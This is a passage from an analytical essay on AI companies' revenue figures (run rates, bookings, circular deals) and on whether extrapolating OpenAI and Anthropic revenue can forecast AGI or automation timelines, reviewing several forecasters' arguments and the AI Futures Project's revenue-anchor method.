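The Information's version suggests a simpler mistake. The investor may have added Friar's 70% to the widely seen August figure of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion, or "almost $70 billion". But the August figure already included half of the quarter's growth. The investor should have started from the run rate at the end of June, which would have been about $29 billion if it grew 70% to reach $50 billion. This is a guess, but the arithmetic fits closely.

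Grossing up, by contrast, can't easily produce so large a gap. OpenAI's partners would have to be keeping $20 billion out of $70 billion, or 29%, whereas the equivalent for Anthropic is 6–10%. Adding all of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to its own cloud customers could make up the difference. But according to Dina, OpenAI stopped receiving a share of those sales around April, when the two companies revised their agreement, so it would be odd to count them as OpenAI's revenue by any method. The August figure reportedly still included some of that income, which makes it slightly too high as well. According to 董, investors who tried the conversion concluded that they didn't have enough information to do it accurately.

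OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, a number that leaked in November and supports the lower run-rate figure. Revenue for the quarter would have been about $9.7 billion if the run rate had climbed steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion, and about $13.6 billion if it had climbed steadily from $41 billion to $70 billion.

The error would have badly distorted an extrapolation. A rise from $40 billion to $50 billion between mid-August and the end of September is equivalent to growing about sixfold in a year, while a rise to $70 billion over the same weeks is equivalent to growing more than eightyfold. Hardly anybody would have believed the second rate, but a forecaster who averaged it with earlier data would still have drawn too steep a curve.

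Bloomberg reported on October 9 that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. This forecast used OpenAI's own basis and was unrelated to the retracted figure. OpenAI now looks unlikely to meet it, because the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below what the company had planned for by then. If the stall lasts through December, it will reduce OpenAI's 2026 revenue by only about $2.4 billion, and the total should be around $35 billion.

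### Bookings and remaining performance obligations

Bookings are the value of the contracts customers sign in a given period. Remaining performance obligations are the part of signed contracts that a company has not yet delivered and so has not yet counted as revenue. If a bank signs a three-year contract for $36 million, the seller records $36 million in bookings at once. After a year of even use, the seller has recognized $12 million as revenue and has $24 million in remaining performance obligations.

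Anthropic's customer commitments totaled $13.8 billion at the end of September, up from $10.8 billion at the end of June, according to Sacra. That is less than eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace, and some of it may not be due for years. Most of the revenue in any forecast for 2027 therefore depends on decisions that customers have yet to make. A low total doesn't necessarily mean that customers are about to leave, because those who pay by usage without a commitment add nothing to it.

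Anthropic itself has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It has to pay $69.8 billion of this in the twelve months after September 2026, which is about five times the total that customers have contracted to pay Anthropic.

When an AI company commits to buying cloud computing, its supplier counts the commitment as a booking. A cloud company's large backlog of AI orders therefore partly reflects what Anthropic and OpenAI expect to earn, since they can pay only out of future revenue or money from investors. A forecaster who already relies on the AI companies' revenue growth should be wary of treating their suppliers' order books as independent evidence of demand.

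Not all of these contracts are firm, either. According to capefearadvisors, SpaceX's prospectus describes an agreement to provide Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029. Either side may cancel on ninety days' notice, so at any given moment Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion.

### Circular sales and double counting

Some of the companies that sell computing power to AI developers also invest in them. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion on Google's cloud. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in all, Anthropic owed at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which resell its models. Critics suspect that the companies are passing the same money back and forth and counting it as sales.

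If Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Google's cloud, Google's revenue rises by $10 billion but Anthropic's doesn't, because raising capital is not a sale. This kind of circular deal therefore inflates the suppliers' revenue first. It would inflate Anthropic's only if a supplier bought Claude in return for Anthropic's business, or bought more of it than it needed in order to support its investment. Investors' money can also raise sales indirectly, by letting a developer charge less than its costs.

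Loans can tie the companies together even more tightly. capefearadvisors describes a separate entity with about $35 billion of debt, set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chip company, has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. The details are scattered across four other companies' filings. This arrangement doesn't add to Anthropic's revenue, but if that revenue fell short, the losses could spread to companies whose own sales figures had seemed to confirm the boom.

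Start-ups that resell access to models are a more direct problem. Suppose programmers pay a start-up $100 for a coding tool, and the start-up pays Anthropic $120 for the model behind it, covering the difference with venture capital. Anthropic's $120 is real revenue, but users paid only $100. If investors stop covering the difference, the start-up will have to raise its prices or buy less from Anthropic. Anyone who adds the two companies' revenue together to measure the industry will get $220, more than twice what users spent.

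Gross reporting causes a smaller overlap of the same kind. In the earlier example, the cloud company counts its $20 as revenue, and Anthropic counts the same $20 within its $100. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic should contain little double counting, because as rivals they presumably buy little from each other. It does include what start-ups pay them out of venture capital.

Without a list of customers, it is hard to say how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from start-ups that depend on investors' money. Even if its five largest customers were all such start-ups, about three-quarters of its revenue would have come from other customers. Smaller start-ups would add to the total. But sales to start-ups could explain much of a twelvefold rise in a year only if they were a large part of the business and grew at least as fast as the rest of it, and the five largest customers' share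 seems to be falling.

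## From a revenue curve to a date

If revenue grows by the same factor every year, a short formula gives the time it needs to reach a threshold:

years = ln(threshold ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(growth factor)

A company with $100 billion in annual revenue that triples every year will reach $900 billion in ln(9) ÷ ln(3) = 2 years. The first logarithm measures how much revenue still has to grow, and the second measures how much it grows in one year.

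To use the formula, a forecaster has to choose whose revenue to extrapolate, what growth factor to apply, and how much revenue to treat as a sign that the milestone has been reached. The published versions differ on all three.

| Forecaster and milestone | Starting revenue | Yearly growth factor | Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt: AI is a fifth of US GDP | $10B (AI companies, US only, 2025) | 3 | $600B | Early to mid-2029 |
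| Greenblatt: remote work automated | $20B (AI companies, 2025) | 3 | $2T | Late 2029 |
| Erdil: remote work automated | About $100B (Nvidia, 2024) | About 2 (implied) | $20T | 2032–2033 |
| Larsen: AGI | $10B (Anthropic, end of 2025) | 10 | $100B to $10T | End of 2026 to end of 2028 |
| You and Bye: AI matches the world economy | About $100B (OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2026) | 3 | About $100T | About 2032 |

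### What the thresholds stand for

Greenblatt made his estimates in 2025, in response to Erdil's essay. He expected AI companies to earn about $20 billion that year, half of it in the United States, and assumed that AI adds ten times as much to GDP as the companies earn, because their customers keep most of the benefit. A fifth of US GDP is about $6 trillion, so AI would add that much when US revenue reached $600 billion. That is 60 times his starting figure of $10 billion, and revenue that tripled every year would reach it in 3.7 years. Most of the increase would come in the final year, when the US economy would be growing by around 10%.

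His estimate for remote work follows the same steps. If automating all remote work is worth $20 trillion a year and AI companies collect a tenth of that, they earn $2 trillion. Revenue of $20 billion has to grow a hundredfold, which takes 4.2 years.

Erdil also values the world's remote work at $20 trillion a year. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, so these jobs pay $7.4 trillion a year in the US. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. He lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

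Greenblatt thinks remote work will be automated when AI companies earn a tenth of this wage bill, whereas Erdil extends the revenue curve until it equals the whole bill. This difference explains nearly all of the gap between their dates. Erdil's extrapolation takes seven or eight years, which he also describes as "around a decade", and implies that Nvidia's revenue roughly doubles every year. Revenue that doubles every year takes 3.3 years to grow tenfold. Erdil's curve would therefore reach Greenblatt's threshold that much sooner, in a little over four years, which is also how long Greenblatt's curve takes.

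Greenblatt's threshold seems the more plausible of the two, because an employer has little reason to replace staff with AI that costs as much. But a tenth is still a guess, and he allows that GDP might rise by only three or five times AI revenue, which would delay his forecast by up to a year.

In early 2026, Larsen supposed that the leading AI company will earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives. By AGI he meant AI whose removal would slow AI research more than removing the human researchers would. Anthropic had a run rate of about $10 billion at the end of 2025. If that grew tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028.

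Larsen justified the top of the range by arguing that if one company earned about a tenth of world output, the whole AI industry would probably earn at least half of it, and AI that could do that would probably be AGI. He chose the bottom because AGI within the year seemed unlikely, which is a belief about timelines rather than about what AGI would earn. The early end of his forecast is therefore partly an assumption he put into the calculation.

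One reader objected that $100 billion is far too low, since Walmart sells about $700 billion of goods a year and Toyota about $330 billion, and neither is close to AGI. Another replied that Walmart mostly takes a larger share of existing spending, while AI companies create new spending. That is only partly true, because a firm that pays for AI instead of hiring also redirects money it would have spent anyway.

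A more serious difficulty is that modest AI can pass a high revenue threshold if it has enough time to spread. You and Bye estimate that if the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic exceeds $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models never improve after that. If they are right, combined revenue of $600 billion would not show that models had become much more capable than those of 2027.

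Some of Larsen's readers made a similar point about $10 trillion. They could imagine that after another decade of adoption, AI only slightly better than today's could earn that much. A defender of the argument agreed, and suggested limiting the argument to the next few years. If a company earned $10 trillion by 2029, there would have been too little time to build products around mediocre AI and rebuild whole industries to use them, so the AI itself would have to be very good. This limit improves the argument, but it also means that a revenue threshold needs a deadline, because the same $10 trillion would be much weaker evidence in 2040.

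For a narrower threshold, the AI Futures Project has suggested watching whether revenue from AI coding is about to overtake the combined income of all software engineers, as a sign that the Automated Coder is near. Those incomes are easier to measure than the value of automating an economy. But AI could take over most programming and still bring in much less money than the programmers did, so Greenblatt and Erdil's disagreement would apply here too. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses revenue less directly, to help estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) the Automated Coder requires. A separate model then estimates when developers will have that much.

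### Whose revenue to extend

Larsen's early date depends on extrapolating Anthropic's revenue alone. The company's run rate rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion on October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). It grew roughly elevenfold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together grew from $6.5 billion to about $131 billion over the same period, or about fivefold a year.

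The difference is entirely due to Anthropic's growing share of the pair's revenue, which rose from 15% to 62%. That share can't keep rising so fast for long, because even taking all of OpenAI's customers would increase Anthropic's revenue by a factor of only 1.6. To keep growing tenfold a year, Anthropic would need the whole market to grow about twice as fast as it has since the start of 2025. One of Larsen's readers noticed that with such growth, Anthropic would earn $10 trillion at the end of 2028, while OpenAI would earn $800 billion on projections available at the time.

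So far, though, Anthropic is nearly on Larsen's schedule. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), a short Chinese news item, reports that the run rate rose by $10 billion in October, to about $81 billion. Two more monthly increases of that size would bring it to about $101 billion at the end of December, close to the bottom of his range. Passing that mark wouldn't show that AGI had arrived, since Larsen allowed for up to two more years of growth.

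Erdil prefers to extrapolate the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Nvidia publishes quarterly accounts, and its sales cover more of the industry because it sells to the big technology companies as well as to AI developers. But its customers buy chips in advance, hoping to earn money from them later. By Erdil's figures, the world spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, when the AI industry was earning only tens of billions of dollars. Nvidia's sales therefore depend heavily on what investors and executives expect from AI, and those expectations are part of what the forecaster is trying to test. The case for using Nvidia is also weaker than it was in 2025, because Anthropic now publishes quarterly accounts too.

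The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic seems a better measure than either of these. It doesn't count customers switching between the two companies as growth, and it comes from people and firms that use AI. It omits Google and the rest of the market. Starting instead from the whole industry's revenue of nearly $200 billion would bring a forecast forward by about five months if revenue triples every year.

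### The calculation from late 2026

Anthropic's $81 billion and OpenAI's run rate of roughly $50 billion, which Forlini reports for the end of November, add up to about $130 billion. The table applies the formula to that starting point, with the year of arrival in brackets.

| Yearly growth factor | $600B | $2T | $10T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 3.8 years (2030) | 6.7 years (2033) | 10.7 years (2037) |
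| 2 | 2.2 years (2029) | 3.9 years (2030) | 6.3 years (2033) |
| 3 | 1.4 years (2028) | 2.5 years (2029) | 4.0 years (2030) |
| 5 | 1.0 years (2027) | 1.7 years (2028) | 2.7 years (2029) |

Greenblatt's $600 billion covered only US revenue. If half of AI revenue still comes from the United States, that is equivalent to $1.2 trillion worldwide, which revenue would reach in two years, at the end of 2028, if it tripled each year. His $2 trillion was a worldwide figure, and at the same growth rate revenue would now reach it in the first half of 2029, slightly earlier than he calculated in 2025.

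The starting revenue has little effect on the projected date. In October, OpenAI's run rate turned out to be about $20 billion lower than previously reported, according to Mills. If revenue triples yearly, adding that much to today's total would bring the $2 trillion date forward by only seven weeks. Confusing run rate with revenue booked over the past year can cause a larger error. Anthropic booked about $35 billion over the twelve months to September, and treating that as its current annual rate of sales would put the date about nine months too late.

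The date depends most on the growth factor, because an error in it compounds every year until revenue reaches the threshold, whereas an error in the threshold counts only once. Suppose again that revenue triples every year and the threshold is $2 trillion. Doubling the threshold would delay the date by less than eight months, but halving the growth factor to 1.5 would delay it by more than four years.

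But forecasters disagree about thresholds by much larger multiples. Moving from $600 billion to $10 trillion, a seventeenfold increase, adds 2.6 years if revenue triples yearly and almost seven years if it grows by half, so the choice of threshold matters much more to somebody who expects slow growth. Slow growth also makes crossing the threshold less informative. If revenue took until 2037 to reach $10 trillion, AI much like today's would have had a decade to spread, and the total might be weak evidence about AGI.

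The growth factor is also hard to pin down. The combined run rate grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025. Anthropic's recent figures vary even more. TMTPost's number implies a run rate of $71 billion at the end of September, up about 9% from a reported $65 billion at the end of July. That pace would multiply revenue by only 1.7 in a year. The run rate then rose by about 14% in October alone, a pace that would multiply it by 4.9 in a year. Recent data for one company can therefore support almost any row of the table, depending on the months used.

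### If growth slows

The formula's least realistic assumption is that the growth factor never changes. Erdil's own forecast includes a slowdown. He noticed that Nvidia's annualized revenue had grown in a straight line since early 2023, rising by about $20 billion every quarter. At that rate it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion, which he thought much too pessimistic. He settled on a path between the straight line and the exponential, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Nvidia's revenue has since returned to doubling about once a year, which weakens the evidence for his particular path, but some slowdown still seems likely.

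You and Bye describe another path that they would have considered natural before 2026, in which revenue triples, then doubles, then grows by 50%, and then settles at the 20–30% annual growth of today's large technology companies. Both paths in the next table start from $130 billion. The assumptions are that revenue on Erdil's path first doubles at a rate that would triple it in a year, and that You and Bye's path spends one year at each stage before settling at 25% annual growth.

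| Path from late 2026 | $600B | $2T | $10T | $20T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue triples every year | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 4.0 years | 4.6 years |
| Each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last | 1.8 years | 4.6 years | 12.5 years | 18.4 years |
| Growth settles at 25% a year | 1.6 years | 5.4 years | 12.6 years | 15.7 years |

A slowdown of either kind delays revenue of $600 billion by only a few months, but it delays revenue of $10 trillion by more than eight years. The objection that growth always slows therefore matters little for forecasts with low thresholds, at least if the slowdown is gradual. A stronger objection to those forecasts is that such revenue needn't mean very capable AI. Raising the threshold weakens this second objection but strengthens the first, so a forecaster can't avoid both by choosing a different number.

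The table also shows how much Erdil's long timeline depends on his revenue threshold. He wrote that a slowdown of any size would put the automation of remote work decades away. On his path from late 2026, revenue reaches $20 trillion around 2045, which happens to match his median of about 20 years from 2025. But it reaches Greenblatt's $2 trillion in 2031. Somebody who accepted Erdil's case for slower growth, but thought that AI companies would collect a tenth of the value they create, would still have a short timeline.

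### How much weight the forecasters give it

None of these writers treats the date from the formula as a forecast. Greenblatt says he doesn't particularly like the method, and he expects growth to slow. He gave about a 35% chance that revenue would keep growing at least exponentially until AI made up a fifth of US GDP, with more than $600 billion in revenue, before 2030. He gave about a 30% chance that the trend would hold until revenue reached the $2 trillion needed to automate remote work. He concluded that the extrapolation makes timelines under four years look plausible but doesn't make them more likely than not, and that it can't rule out much longer ones because progress might slow.

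Revenue has since grown fast enough to make the financial part of his 35% scenario easier to achieve. When he wrote, US revenue had to grow by a factor of about 2.4 every year to pass $600 billion by the end of 2029. Now it only has to double each year, from about $65 billion. Revenue growth doesn't show whether AI really adds ten times as much to GDP as its makers earn. If it doesn't, $600 billion in revenue would fall well short of a fifth of the economy.

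Erdil gave a 30% chance of full automation within ten years, which is roughly the outcome he would expect if revenue growth didn't slow. So he and Greenblatt were about equally doubtful that the trend would last, and they disagreed mainly about how soon continued growth would matter.

Larsen attaches no probability to his argument. He is more comfortable with his revenue threshold than with one based on benchmarks or computing power, because revenue reflects what AI does in the real world. Despite his doubts about the growth rate, he could imagine it holding until AGI. You and Bye write that their six-year figure is "not really a reasonable forecast" and offer it as a way to grasp how fast revenue is growing. If revenue triples again in the next year, they say, five such years will remain.

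Greenblatt has since moved toward shorter timelines for other reasons. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, up from about 15%, and calls his guesses unstable. He also expects AIs to do much better in the near term on very large programming tasks whose results are easy to check.

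## Whether a revenue trend can count as evidence for AGI

One of Larsen's readers objected that his argument is circular whatever numbers it uses. In this reader's summary, Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold a year, so it will soon reach $10 trillion, and since that is possible only with AGI, Anthropic will build AGI. The reader compared this to seeing a puppy double in size over a few weeks, projecting that it will outgrow Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books, and concluding that it must be a mutant because only a mutant could grow that big.

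Another reader replied that every puppy we know of has stopped growing, whereas AI could in principle do everything that humans do in the economy. The critic agreed that the puppy was a poor analogy for AI but held to the logical point. If $10 trillion in revenue requires AGI, then every future with the revenue is also a future with AGI, so the revenue can't be the more probable of the two:

P($10 trillion by 2029) ≤ P(AGI by 2029)

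Suppose a skeptic gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2029. If AI revenue can't reach $10 trillion by then without AGI, she must give that revenue at most a 5% chance too. Extending the current trend to $10 trillion won't change her mind, because her doubts about AGI already lead her to expect slower growth.

She could satisfy the inequality by changing either number, though. If she had good reason, independent of her views on AGI, to think that a trend like this one has a 30% chance of lasting until 2029, she would have to raise her probability of AGI to at least 30%. So the argument is circular unless it includes an independent reason to expect growth to continue. Larsen, who suspected that growth would slow, didn't offer one.

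A defender of Larsen thought the problem was the word "AGI". Without it, the argument is just that at current growth Claude will take over huge parts of the economy within a couple of years. The critic was happy with that edit. But the edited argument is only a forecast that growth will continue, and it still needs support.

The circularity objection defeats the strong version of the argument when its only evidence for AGI is projected revenue, but it doesn't affect the weak version, which relies on money customers have already paid. OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined revenue run rate of about $130 billion whether or not AGI is coming.

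### The sandwich chain

Bouchard, replying to Schubert, argued that extrapolated revenue is no evidence at all. Anthropic's run rate rose from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026, a factor of 300 in three years. Another three years at that pace would take it to $9 trillion, and three more to $2.7 quadrillion, or 24 times what the world now produces. The world economy would have to grow by about 70% a year to reach that level, but it has grown by 3% or 4% a year for decades, which is a longer trend than Anthropic's. Since the two trends can't both continue, a forecaster needs evidence beyond the trends themselves to decide which will break.

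Bouchard then applied the same reasoning to Jersey Mike's Subs, an American sandwich chain whose revenue grew from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025, or roughly 15% a year. If that trend continued, the chain's revenue would eventually exceed the size of the US economy. Bouchard argued that only the invention of AGI could explain revenue that large, so by Larsen's logic, the chain's current revenue is evidence that it will invent AGI.

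Bouchard's arithmetic is wrong. Bouchard claims the sandwich chain would pass the US economy within 30 years, but at that growth rate its revenue would still be under $400 billion by then, and passing the economy would take about 60 years. The logical point still holds, because anything that keeps growing faster than the economy will eventually outgrow it. The method gives an absurd answer for a sandwich chain, and a more believable answer for AI doesn't make it sound.

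Bouchard instead wants a causal explanation, the kind that investors look for before they buy a stock that has been going up. Bouchard quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that predicting a trend without explaining its cause amounts to saying that a wizard did it.

### Replies to the sandwich objection

The best reply is that revenue means something different when the product is a general tool. One defender of the argument stated the premise that language models become more like AGI as they become more useful, and that revenue tracks their usefulness. If Jersey Mike's grew as fast as Anthropic from the same size, something dramatic would be happening to society, but it wouldn't be AGI. A sandwich chain can increase its sales a thousandfold by selling more of the same product, whereas a model developer whose sales grow that much has probably found customers for many kinds of work that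 its earlier models couldn't do.

The same defender argued that language models are approaching a level of revenue that would itself be strong evidence of AGI, and that the sandwich objection weakens as they get closer. The defender said this didn't rely on extrapolating indefinitely, and that hardly anybody would call the models a narrow product if they earned $10 trillion a year and were still improving quickly. Another commenter proposed a lower threshold, using AI-generated estimates that the world's knowledge work is worth about $35 trillion a year and that AI creates about six times as much value as its makers collect. On those estimates, replacing all knowledge work would correspond to about $6 trillion in annual revenue. Because adoption lags behind ability, this commenter would treat even $1–3 trillion, with strong growth, as fairly strong evidence of AGI.

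Current revenue is well below all of these levels. It was premature for Josh You to argue in May that Anthropic's growth had already ruled out the possibility that language models are simply the next internet or smartphone. Those technologies brought their leading companies about $1 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to grow nearly eightfold to match that, and their growth slowed in the autumn.

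You and Bye also come closer than most to providing the cause that Bouchard asks for. They suggest that revenue took off in early 2026 because coding agents had passed a critical threshold of ability in late 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had similarly turned OpenAI from a niche business into a large one in 2023, before its growth slowed to a tripling in 2024. On this account, each new ability starts an S-curve, in which sales grow quickly at first and level off as the market fills, and the long trend is the sum of several such curves.

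This fits Anthropic's accounts for 2026, in which two extraordinary quarters were followed by a slower one. A forecaster would also need to know how many such thresholds are left, and can't learn that from revenue. You and Bye mention large projects and the automation of office work outside programming as possible remaining thresholds.

You and Bye describe a second cause, a loop in which revenue pays for computing power, which improves the models, which then bring in more revenue. If the loop is strong, revenue helps to predict AGI because it helps to fund it, even if revenue is a poor measure of what models can do today. Jersey Mike's has no such loop, because spending its profits on new shops doesn't improve its sandwiches.

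The AI Futures Project largely shares Bouchard's preference for causes. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it preferred to forecast what drives revenue rather than revenue itself. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* treats revenue as depending on model capability rather than the date, so its forecast can allow for a slowdown in data center construction.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

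*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, proposes a default expectation for forecasters who have no good explanation of what causes a trend. Alexander agrees that it is best to understand the process behind a trend. Airspeed records, for example, stopped at about 3,500 km/h because engines had reached their limits and nobody had enough reason to pay for something better. But forecasters who merely felt that a trend had gone on long enough have often been wrong. They predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it kept growing.

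Alexander recommends Lindy's Law for a process that we don't understand at all. The law assumes that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so he expects it to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. His numbers match a formula in which a trend that has lasted *T* years has a *T* / (*T* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more.

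Alexander was writing about AI capabilities, but the formula also shows how AI revenue differs from sandwich sales. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has at least tripled every year for about three years, and the Jersey Mike's figures also cover three years.

| Outcome | Further years of the trend needed | Chance under the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $2 trillion | 2.5 | 55% |
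| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $10 trillion | 4 | 43% |
| Jersey Mike's outgrows today's US economy | 60 | 5% |

Extrapolating AI revenue to $10 trillion assumes that a trend will last a little more than twice as long as it has so far, compared with about twenty times as long in the sandwich example. This comparison relies only on the dates, not on any theory about AI.

Bouchard rejects Lindy's Law, which predicts that something will last as long again as it already has. Somebody who applied it to a show every day would be wrong on closing night, when it would predict that the show was only halfway through its run. This objection is weak, because a rule about probabilities can be wrong on one night of every run and still be right on average. Bouchard's better example is a driver who has covered 100 meters and sees a wall 10 meters ahead. The rule doesn't account for the wall, and it also doesn't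 account for the fact that companies' growth usually slows as they get bigger, so the percentages for AI in the table are probably too high.

Alexander, like Schubert, puts the burden of proof on people who expect the trend to stop. But under Alexander's own rule, a three-year-old trend has an even chance of ending within the next three years, so neither side's view of revenue should be the default.

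### Updating on a year of growth

The weak version of the argument is easier to assess as a problem in probability. A forecaster starts with some odds that AGI is near, sees another year of revenue and multiplies the odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(this growth if AGI is near) ÷ P(this growth if AI is an ordinary technology)

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that either AGI will arrive within five years, or AI is a large but ordinary technology, like the smartphone, and AGI is decades away. A forecaster gives the first possibility a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. She thinks revenue has a 60% chance of tripling next year if AGI is near and a 20% chance if AI is ordinary. If revenue triples, she multiplies her odds by the ratio of those two chances, which is 3. Her odds become 3 to 4, and her probability that AGI is near rises from 20% to 43%.

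The next table keeps the 60% fixed and changes only how surprising a tripling would be from an ordinary technology.

| Chance of tripling if AI is ordinary | Ratio | AGI near, after a tripling | AGI near, after no tripling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 10 | 71% | 10% |
| 20% | 3 | 43% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 23% | 17% |
| 60% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

People who agree about every revenue figure can still disagree about whether a year of growth is strong evidence for short timelines or no evidence at all, because they disagree about how fast an ordinary but very popular technology might grow. Anyone who would become more confident in short timelines after a fast year has to become less confident after a slow one. It would help if forecasters wrote down, before the year began, how likely fast growth would be if timelines were short and how likely it would be if they were long.

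Even if AGI were decades away, a 20% or higher chance of another fast year seems reasonable. We already know that Claude and ChatGPT are exceptionally successful products, and many of their customers are still finding new uses for them. An estimate of 6% seems too low because it is based only on how rarely companies this big even double their revenue in a year.

For the same reason, a forecaster shouldn't apply a ratio of 3 again every year. Three such years would multiply her odds by 27 and raise her probability from 20% to 87%. Whatever made revenue triple in one year, such as a popular new kind of product, probably makes a tripling more likely in the next, so each further year is weaker evidence than the one before. A year of faster growth than both hypotheses predicted could still be strong evidence if one hypothesis explained it much better than the other.

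The 60% is also uncertain, because AGI might be near without revenue growing quickly. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that models could become arbitrarily capable while competition between similar labs held revenue down. Economists may also be right that very capable AI would change the economy slowly. Schubert cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI outperformed the best humans at research, coding and leadership by 2030. He doubts that they had thought much about the question, though one commenter replied that the survey seemed to have selected economists who work on it. If either possibility lowered the 60% to 30%, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5, and a tripling would raise the forecaster's probability only to 27%.

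Her starting point matters just as much. Another of Larsen's readers compared his argument to the claim that there must be life elsewhere because there are so many planets. Having more planets does make life elsewhere more likely, but nobody can say how likely without knowing the chance of life on each one. Similarly, a person who starts at 1% and applies a ratio of 3 ends up at only about 3%. So the weak version stands, but it only establishes the direction in which a skeptic should revise her estimate, not what the final estimate should be.

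### Whether AI like today's could earn trillions

Larsen's argument also requires that no company could earn $10 trillion without AGI. One defender reasoned that to earn that much, Anthropic would have to sell Claude to almost every industry and provide a lot of value in each. If Claude still lacked some major human ability, it couldn't do the work that required that ability, and Anthropic would earn less than $10 trillion.

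Other readers suggested ways that AI could earn very large revenues without being AGI. AI might earn a tenth of world output while people still did most of the skilled manual work. One reader guessed that the world already spends about $10 trillion on expertise such as engineering, medicine and law. A company without competitors could collect much of that money with AI that was excellent in those fields but bad at comedy, physical work or AI research. Such AI wouldn't be AGI by Larsen's own definition, which depends on how much AI contributes to AI research.

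Today's AI might also earn trillions just by spreading for long enough. Craig Green, commenting on Schubert's essay, thinks that even if technical problems delayed AGI, current models could drive significant economic growth once there is enough computing power to run them and firms have had time to reorganize their work. It seems quite possible for revenue to grow from $130 billion to $2 trillion in ten years. That would take growth of 31% a year, which is only slightly faster than today's big technology companies grow.

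Reaching $10 trillion in ten years would take growth of 54% a year, which is much harder to believe. That sum is half of what Erdil estimates the world pays for all remote work, and it would be spent on AI that still couldn't do most of those jobs alone. Competition would also limit revenue. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the best Chinese models only about four months behind the leading ones on one index of ability, although its authors suspect the true gap is larger. If the leaders stopped improving, their rivals would catch up and prices would fall. Wider use might then bring in surprisingly little extra money.

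Reaching $10 trillion in revenue by 2029, the deadline one of Larsen's defenders proposed, would be good evidence of AGI, since revenue would have to more than quadruple every year. The evidence would be weaker at $2 trillion, which requires revenue to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. Customers who pay by usage can increase their spending very quickly, and Anthropic's existing customers recently paid about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Useful but limited AI might therefore bring in $2 trillion within a few years.

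One reader asked whether people in the Middle Ages would have counted tractors as AGI. Most people then worked on farms, so a machine that could do only farm work could have taken over most of the economy. This suggests looking at which industries pay for AI as well as how much they pay. If AI companies earned $1 trillion almost entirely from software firms, AI might be useful only for programming. The same amount from hospitals, law firms, factories and schools would be much better evidence of general ability.

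## Revenue as a measure of AI capability

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a method for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive, which it calls the revenue anchor. Unlike a plot of revenue against time, the method accounts for how good the models are by relating a developer's revenue to its models' ability. Users guess how much the leading developer will be earning when the Automated Coder arrives and convert that revenue to a level of ability. They then use a separate forecast of how fast ability will improve to estimate when models will reach that level.

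The project wanted an alternative to METR's time horizons, which its earlier forecasts relied on, because modest disagreements about them had enormous effects on the forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that a single parameter, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

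### How the revenue anchor works

The project measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from a model's results on many benchmarks. In August it put the current score at 161, rising by 15 points a year, and found that revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15 points. Anthropic was the leading developer, with a run rate of $65 billion, so the relationship is:

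revenue = $65 billion × 10^((ECI − 161) ÷ 15)

A score of 176 would go with revenue of $650 billion, for instance. To find the score that goes with a given revenue, we can rearrange the formula:

ECI = 161 + 15 × log₁₀(revenue ÷ $65 billion)

Suppose a forecaster guesses that the leading developer will earn $1 trillion a year when the Automated Coder arrives. (This threshold is invented, like the others below.)

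1. $1 trillion is 15.4 times $65 billion, and the base-10 logarithm of 15.4 is 1.19.
2. Multiplying by 15 gives 17.8 points, so the Automated Coder needs a score of about 179.
3. At 15 points a year, models will reach that score in a little over 14 months, or October 2027.

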